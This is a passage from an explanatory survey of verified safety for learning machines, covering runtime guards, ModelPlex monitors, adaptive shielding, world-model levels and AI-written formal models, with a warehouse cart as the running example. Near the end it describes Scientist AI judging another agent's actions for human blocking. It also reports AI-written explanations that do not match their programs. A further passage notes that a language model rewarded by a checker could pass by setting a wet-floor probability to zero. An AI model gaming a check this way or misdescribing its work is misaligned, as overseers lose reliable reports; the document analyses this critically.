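A wrong guard can also block the right action. At Warsaw, the A320 software that guarded against deploying the spoilers and thrust reversers in the air also prevented the crew from using them for nine seconds on the runway. A guard is therefore an additional model that can be wrong, and its mistakes can do more harm the more authority it has.

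Ma and colleagues propose that a world model should test the guard's assumptions during operation. They keep the two components separate:

1. The world model predicts what each possible action would lead to. It also checks whether the sensor data are recent, whether its own predictions apply to the present situation, and whether the backup can still work.
2. It passes its predictions, its uncertainty and any unsupported assumptions to the safety filter.
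3. The filter accepts, changes or rejects the action under its own rules.
4. The machine compares what happens next with the predictions and updates the checks.

If an assumption lacks support, the machine can change its plan, gather more information, wait, or give up the manoeuvre. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot carrying a load over a floor of unknown friction can test its footing before it puts its weight down. The cart could test its brakes lightly in an empty aisle. If it measured a deceleration of 1 m/s² instead of at least 4, the guard's speed limit for a 30 m gap would drop from 15.5 to about 7.7 m/s.

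The direction in which the learned model can change the guard matters a great deal. Suppose engineers let the model's warnings lower b but never raise it above 4. A false warning would then slow the cart down, and a missed warning would leave the cart no worse off than with the original guard. If the model could also raise b, one error about a shiny floor could remove the protection. On a public road, even lowering b carries a risk, because a car that suddenly slows can cause a collision.

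Ma and colleagues present this as a research direction, not a tested system. They acknowledge its main limit, which is that better-calibrated probabilities cannot reveal a hazard the model cannot represent. A world model trained only on dry floors might not detect an error in the guard's value of b until the cart begins to slide.

### A physical model with a veto

Ghosh proposes a different kind of second tier, in which a reduced physical model can block a learned model's output. Engineers wrote the braking guard's formula in full. A reduced model, like the one for cooling data centres, takes its patterns from measurements but has a bound on its error.

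In a data centre, the learned model could search freely for settings that save energy, but each proposal would need the reduced model's approval before the air conditioning changes. Suppose processors must stay below 65 °C and the reduced model predicts 60 °C. With an error of at most 5%, the temperature could reach 63 °C, so the proposal passes. For settings outside the recorded range, where the error might be 10%, the temperature could reach 66 °C, so the reduced model would reject the change.

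Ghosh argues that operators now rely on cautious rules of thumb because they can do only limited harm, even though they are not especially good. A veto would similarly limit the harm a learned controller could do. But the veto is only as reliable as the error bound. When the workload changed to a web crawler, the cooling model's error reached about twice its stated bound without any warning.

The physical model must also predict the effects of actions correctly. Operators usually increase cooling when servers get hot, so their records show strong cooling and high temperatures together. A model fitted to those records alone might predict that more cooling makes the servers hotter. Ghosh therefore recommends testing such models by deliberately changing the settings. Even these tests may not be enough for unfamiliar actions, because reduced models of turbulent flow are known to fail when a control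 action changes the patterns they rely on.

The veto is also reliable only over short periods, because the cooling model's predictions outside its recorded range stayed accurate for tens of seconds at most. A proposal that looks safe for the next 30 seconds might still overheat the servers after ten minutes, so the reduced model should approve it only if the operators can still reverse it after those 30 seconds.

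## Learning within proved limits, and models written by AI for others to check

A guard restricts what a learned model can make a machine do but does not change the model. Engineers can also build a limit into the model's structure, or write a proof that covers whatever the machine learns later. In newer proposals, an AI system drafts the model, and people or proof checkers decide whether to accept it.

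### Networks that cannot lose energy

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy forever. An ordinary neural network trained on recordings of the weight learns this only approximately. If its predictions lose 0.1% of the remaining energy at each step, only 37% is left after 1,000 steps. *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022) shows this effect in a plot of position against momentum, where the true path is a circle and the ordinary network's path spirals inwards.

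*Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) proposed a remedy based on a formulation of mechanics in which a single function determines all the motion. The network takes a position q and a momentum p and returns one number, H(q, p), which plays the part of the energy. The motion then follows from two equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The rate at which H changes along this motion is

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p)(−∂H/∂q) = 0.

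The two terms cancel whatever the network's weights are, so even an untrained network conserves H, apart from small errors from simulating the motion in steps. Training adjusts the weights until the two derivatives match the recorded rates of change.

However, as *Meta-learning Structure-Preserving Dynamics* (2025) explains, the network conserves the energy it has learned, which only approximates the true energy. If it learns a spring that is 21% too stiff, the predicted weight bounces 10% too fast. After five real bounces, the model puts the weight on the opposite side from the real one, even though H has stayed constant throughout. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) adds that standard networks tend to learn smooth energy functions and miss fine detail. The paper reports more accurate long predictions from a network that breaks the energy into separate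 local interactions.

Engineers can also impose the wrong structure. While the cart brakes at a constant rate, the quantity D from the braking proof stays constant, much as energy does, so a network of this kind could fit recordings of the cart slowing down. But it would predict that the cart, once stopped, rolls backwards faster and faster, as a ball thrown upward falls back down. Modeling friction requires a structure that allows energy to be lost.

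For the cart, a simpler restriction is more useful. Engineers could set b = 4 + 4s, where s is a network output limited to values between 0 and 1. The predicted stopping distance from 20 m/s then stays between 25 and 50 m whatever the network learns, so even a faulty training run cannot make it predict 17 m. However, a network trained only on dry floors may still predict 25 m on a wet floor.

### Deriving the runtime test from the proof

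The braking proof applies to a real cart only while the cart behaves as the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method for checking this during operation. From a verified model, their software derives up to three tests:

- The model monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change between the last two sensor readings.
- The controller monitor checks whether the verified rule allows the action that the actual controller has just chosen.
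- The prediction monitor checks whether the machine will still be safe at the next decision if its motion departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

If a test fails, a verified fallback takes over. The controller monitor does the same job as a Simplex switch. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that ModelPlex also proves its tests correct and checks the rest of the model as well as the controller.

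Suppose the cart brakes for a tenth of a second from 20 m/s, and the model allows any braking rate b from 4 to 8 m/s². The new speed must lie between 19.2 and 19.6 m/s. A reading of 19.9 m/s means b is only 1 m/s², so the proof no longer applies.

Checking the safety property itself would reveal a problem only after the cart had hit the obstacle. Checking the invariant is also too late, because the proof guarantees a safe stop only from states where the invariant still holds.

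The test is easy to get wrong when written by hand. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, a controller fills a water tank, and the model sets a stopwatch t to zero before the water flows. Someone copying conditions from the model might require t = 0. But the stopwatch will have been running when the next reading is taken, so the correct condition is that t lies between zero and the longest permitted interval. Their theorem prover avoids such mistakes by starting from the statement that some run of the model connects the two readings, then transforming it by proved steps until the machine has only arithmetic left to do. Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to five earlier models, including cruise control, European train control and a ground robot.

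As in the Simplex design, the controller can be a neural network. For a simple car, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a test that uses only the car's position and the speed the network has picked.

The model monitor must be more tolerant when it uses real sensors. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the test must accept anything from 19.0 to 19.8 m/s, so a floor with b = 2 passes. Comparing readings one second apart would easily detect that floor, but the cart travels 19 m in that second.

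A more serious limit is that the fallback has to work in the situation that triggered it. The cart's fallback is full braking, so if the monitor reacts because the brakes grip poorly, the cart is already doing the only thing it can. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no controller can guarantee safety if reality can differ from the model without bound. A monitor therefore detects that a verified model doesn't match reality, but it keeps the machine safe only if the error is bounded and there is still room to act.

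### A dry-road model and a wet-road model

A failed monitor check shows that the cart's model is wrong but doesn't supply a better one. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The machine discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it, and takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate.

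Suppose the cart has two candidate models, one for a dry road with b = 8 and one for a wet road with b = 4. It is moving at 20 m/s, 100 m from an obstacle. The test from the braking proof requires it to brake by the time it is 27.5 m from the obstacle under the dry-road model, and 53 m under the wet-road model.

1. While both models remain, the cart has to obey the wet one and brake at 53 m.
2. The models agree about coasting and accelerating, so ordinary driving cannot tell them apart. The cart therefore taps the brakes for a tenth of a second while it still has plenty of room.
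3. The dry model predicts a new speed of 19.2 m/s and the wet model predicts 19.6.
4. If the reading is 19.6, the cart discards the dry model and keeps the 53 m limit. If it is 19.2, the cart discards the wet model and, once back at 20 m/s, may wait until 27.5 m.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the machine never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidates is accurate. Every observation fits the accurate model, so it is never discarded, and every permitted action is safe under it. They also describe a version that chooses informative actions, such as the tap on the brakes. If some safe action can always expose each wrong candidate, this version eventually identifies the accurate one with probability 1.

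The candidates can also be learned automatically. One of the paper's procedures takes records of earlier runs and a safety requirement and produces equations of motion, a controller and a proof. It works only for a class of simple linear systems.

In simulated tests of cruise control, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that used a single model. In a second simulation, a car drove through an intersection and then past a pedestrian crossing. These results confirm that the software behaves as the theorem guarantees, but they are not evidence about real roads, because the researchers made sure the right model was among the candidates.

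That assumption is the method's main weakness. Suppose the floor is dry where the cart taps its brakes but wet for the last 30 m, so neither candidate model is accurate for the whole journey. After the tap, the cart discards the wet model, waits until it is 27.5 m from the obstacle to brake, and hits it at about 14 m/s.

Engineers could add a third candidate in which b can take any value between 4 and 8 at any moment. It covers the patchy floor, but no dry reading can rule it out, so the cart would always have to brake at 53 m. The cart can gain speed only if one test of the floor is taken as evidence about the rest. As a compromise, the cart could restore all the candidates at the entrance to each aisle, just as Fulton and Platzer's second simulation restored them when the car finished one part of its task.

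A different problem arises if spilled oil leads to a reading of 19.9 m/s, which contradicts both models and leaves no candidates. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action. The theorem excludes this case, but a real cart needs an explicit rule to stop when its last candidate model is ruled out.

### Spending a budget of risk

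A list of two candidates describes a floor only crudely when its friction can take any value. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a range that narrows during operation. People write a model with unknown quantities and prove that the controller is safe for any values within stated bounds. The machine then uses noisy measurements to tighten the bounds.

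Each measurement-based update carries a small chance of producing a false bound. Feng and colleagues cap the total risk from these updates at ε, and they proved that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the total reaches ε, the machine stops using new measurements to tighten the bounds and continues under those it has.

Suppose the cart starts with b ≥ 4 and takes 25 readings at full braking. They average 8 m/s², and the error in each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average exceeds the true value by more than 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million times. Spending a budget of one in a million therefore gives

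b ≥ 8 − 4.75 × 0.1 ≈ 7.5 m/s².

At 20 m/s, the guaranteed stopping distance falls from 50 m to about 27 m. A stricter budget of one in a billion would weaken the bound only slightly, to b ≥ 7.4. The recursive estimator described earlier also learns from each reading, but it gives no bound of this kind.

The small probabilities depend heavily on the assumed errors. Few sensors have errors that follow a bell curve six standard deviations out, and a stuck sensor repeats the same error 25 times. The risk budgets also add up across journeys, so 1,000 journeys at one in a million each allow a total risk of one in a thousand.

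When a quantity varies from place to place, Feng and colleagues must assume a limit on how fast it changes. One of their simulated trains runs on tracks of unknown slope, and the proof assumes that the slope's effect changes by at most a known amount per metre. A measurement at one point then bounds the slope a little further on. This assumption suits railway gradients but not puddles. The cart's friction can halve within a centimetre at a puddle's edge, so a dry reading gives no bound on the next stretch of floor.

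Across four simulated case studies, no machine with the shield reached an unsafe state. Machines without it did so during training, and in all but one of the environments they still did so afterwards. Turning off the learning of bounds worsened performance every time, so the narrower range is useful in practice. The shield added at most 15% to computing time during training.

### Six levels of world model

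The methods so far in this section rely on people to write the general form of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to help write the model where people or economies are too complex to model by hand. They add that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They rank possible world models by how much safety each would give if it worked.

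| Level | World model | An example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A network that turns camera images directly into braking commands |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking how much credence it gives to known human-made models | A system that proposes many theories of braking, with a check that v²/(2b) ranks high among them |
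| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, possibly written by AI, that human experts have fully audited | A braking program with a term for wetness, which brake engineers have read in full |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics | Limits on b derived from the physics of rubber on wet concrete |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never commands braking and acceleration together |

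The ranking is a little misleading at the top. A wrong world model cannot invalidate a Level 5 guarantee, but such a guarantee cannot include "the cart never hits the obstacle", which is false in a world with ice on the floor. The cart's braking equations do not reach Level 4 or 5, although Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that models written by hand would, because b comes from measurements rather than basic physics. Most engineering models also rely on measured values, so Level 3 is the realistic target for a warehouse.

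One way to reach Level 2 is to learn a probability distribution over theories instead of a single theory. Suppose a system has two theories, one in which shine makes no difference to braking and one in which it doubles the stopping distance, and gives each a probability of one half. A thousand dry stops are equally likely under both theories, so observing them does not change the probabilities. On a shiny floor, the system predicts 25 m or 50 m with equal probability, whereas the single network trained on the same stops predicted 25 ± 1 m.

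This is an advantage, because the system's uncertainty reflects what the data left open. But it depends on someone or something having proposed the second theory. If that theory starts with a probability of one in a million, it still has that probability after the thousand dry stops, and if nobody proposes it, it has no probability at all. Exact calculation over all theories is also usually impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that neural networks can approximate it, with accuracy that improves as they get more computing power.

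### Scientist AI, Engineer AI and Safeguarded AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has based a proposal called Scientist AI on this approach. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes it as a system that forms theories about the world but does not act in it. One part holds the theories with their probabilities, and another uses them to answer questions. When a separate AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the risk of harm, and people could block the action if the risk was too high.

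Worden objects that the short-term plans use neural networks for both parts, so nobody could prove general facts about either. Solvers have proved properties of small networks over whole ranges of inputs, so he goes too far in claiming that people can never reason about a network beyond the cases they have tested. His objection is fair for very large networks. Worden's partial answer is that ordinary software can check probability calculations as well as proofs. This would catch errors in the reasoning but would not detect a missing theory.

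He also argues that a model for controlling AI must cover social life, where theories are much weaker than in physics. Newton's laws have a known range of validity (speeds well below that of light), but theories in economics or psychology rarely have such a clear boundary, and many imply that individual behaviour is unpredictable. A system that accounted for this would assign wide ranges of probability to what people might do, and so would block many harmless actions.

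Worden's own proposal, Engineer AI, would only design devices, such as computer programs. Each device would come with a theory of how it works, simple enough to support proofs that non-AI software could check. The safety argument would then be complete before anyone used the device, whereas Scientist AI would judge actions one at a time.

To illustrate the idea, Worden asked several online AI services to write a program for the area of a circle that crosses the x-axis at a and b and the y-axis at c, and to explain why it was correct. Most of the answers were right. Some programs were wrong, and some explanations did not match the programs they came with. The correct formula is

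area = π(Y² + (a − b)²/4), where Y = (c² + ab)/(2c).

Even this formula fails when c is zero, a case that is easy to miss. The circle then passes through the origin, infinitely many circles fit the description, and the program divides by zero. This small geometry problem is only an illustration, and newer AI systems would probably do better on it. The cheap, machine-checked software proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence that AI can produce a program with a proof, but they don't show whether it can produce an adequate theory of a warehouse or a city.

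The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, funds research in this area through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory (a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together), formal verification and the integration of such tools into society. This public funding is not evidence that anyone can build a trustworthy model of an open environment.

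### Two ways to remove a counterexample

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, sets out in more detail how a machine might draft a model and have it checked during operation. The paper is a research agenda without experiments. When an agent meets something new, such as a blocked warehouse corridor, it would go through a loop:

1. A language model proposes a formal specification of the task, based on human instructions or the agent's first observations.
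2. It writes a world model as a program in a formal language such as PRISM, which describes systems that involve chance.
3. A model checker, which is software that analyses all the behaviour such a program allows, tests it against the specification and returns any counterexamples.
4. The language model revises the program, and a planner uses the result to choose actions.
5. The agent acts, collects new observations and repeats the loop.

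Suppose the program describes a floor that is wet with probability 0.1 and a cart that brakes from 20 m/s when the obstacle is 30 m away. The specification allows a collision probability of at most 0.001. The checker returns a collision probability of 0.1, along with the run in which the floor is wet.

The language model can fix this by making the cart brake at 50 m. It can also set the probability of a wet floor to zero. Both programs pass the check, but with the second one the cart still crashes on wet days. Delgrange suggests training the language model with the checker's verdict as the reward, which would reward both changes equally.

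Fulton and Platzer's work contains a good principle for avoiding this. They treat the equations of motion as assumptions about the world, to be fitted to data, and derive the control rule from those equations and the safety requirement. If Delgrange's loop followed this principle, a counterexample could change the plan, but only observations could change the description of the floor. Even then, a long run of dry days might lead the system to describe the floor as never wet.

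Delgrange recognizes that a learned model may be wrong where the agent has little data. In one example, an agent trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the agent has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the agent has enough evidence about it. He also acknowledges that language models may write inconsistent programs, that repeated checking may be too slow, and that errors in the model or the specification may grow from one round to the next.

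### Reviewers who cannot follow the model

Level 3 depends on experts reading and understanding the whole model. That is realistic for a short program like the braking function in the WorldCoder example, but much less so for the 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions behind the Signal proofs. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 130 hours, and the model might change before the reader finished.

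Omissions are especially hard to find in a long model because there is no wrong line to notice. A fluent explanation can make this worse if reviewers read it instead of the program, since Worden found explanations that described something else. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that change little when translated into ordinary language and back. That would make the explanation more faithful to the model, but if the model covers only dry floors, a faithful explanation will leave out wet ones too.

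The people in charge could measure how good the review is by planting errors. If experts find 18 of 20 planted mistakes, they probably miss about a tenth of similar ones. A panel that approves nearly everything, including the planted mistakes, adds no safety. The test gives little information about how often experts miss mistakes that nobody would think to plant.

Reviewers can check a model more thoroughly if it is small. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to mix levels, with strict models of its machinery and looser ones of the people around it. For the cart, experts could fully audit a short braking model and use a learned model to predict where people will walk. The guarantee for the whole cart depends mostly on the weaker part. If the braking model fails once in a billion hours and the model of people fails once in 10,000, and either failure can cause a collision, the combined bound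 is about one failure in 10,000 hours.
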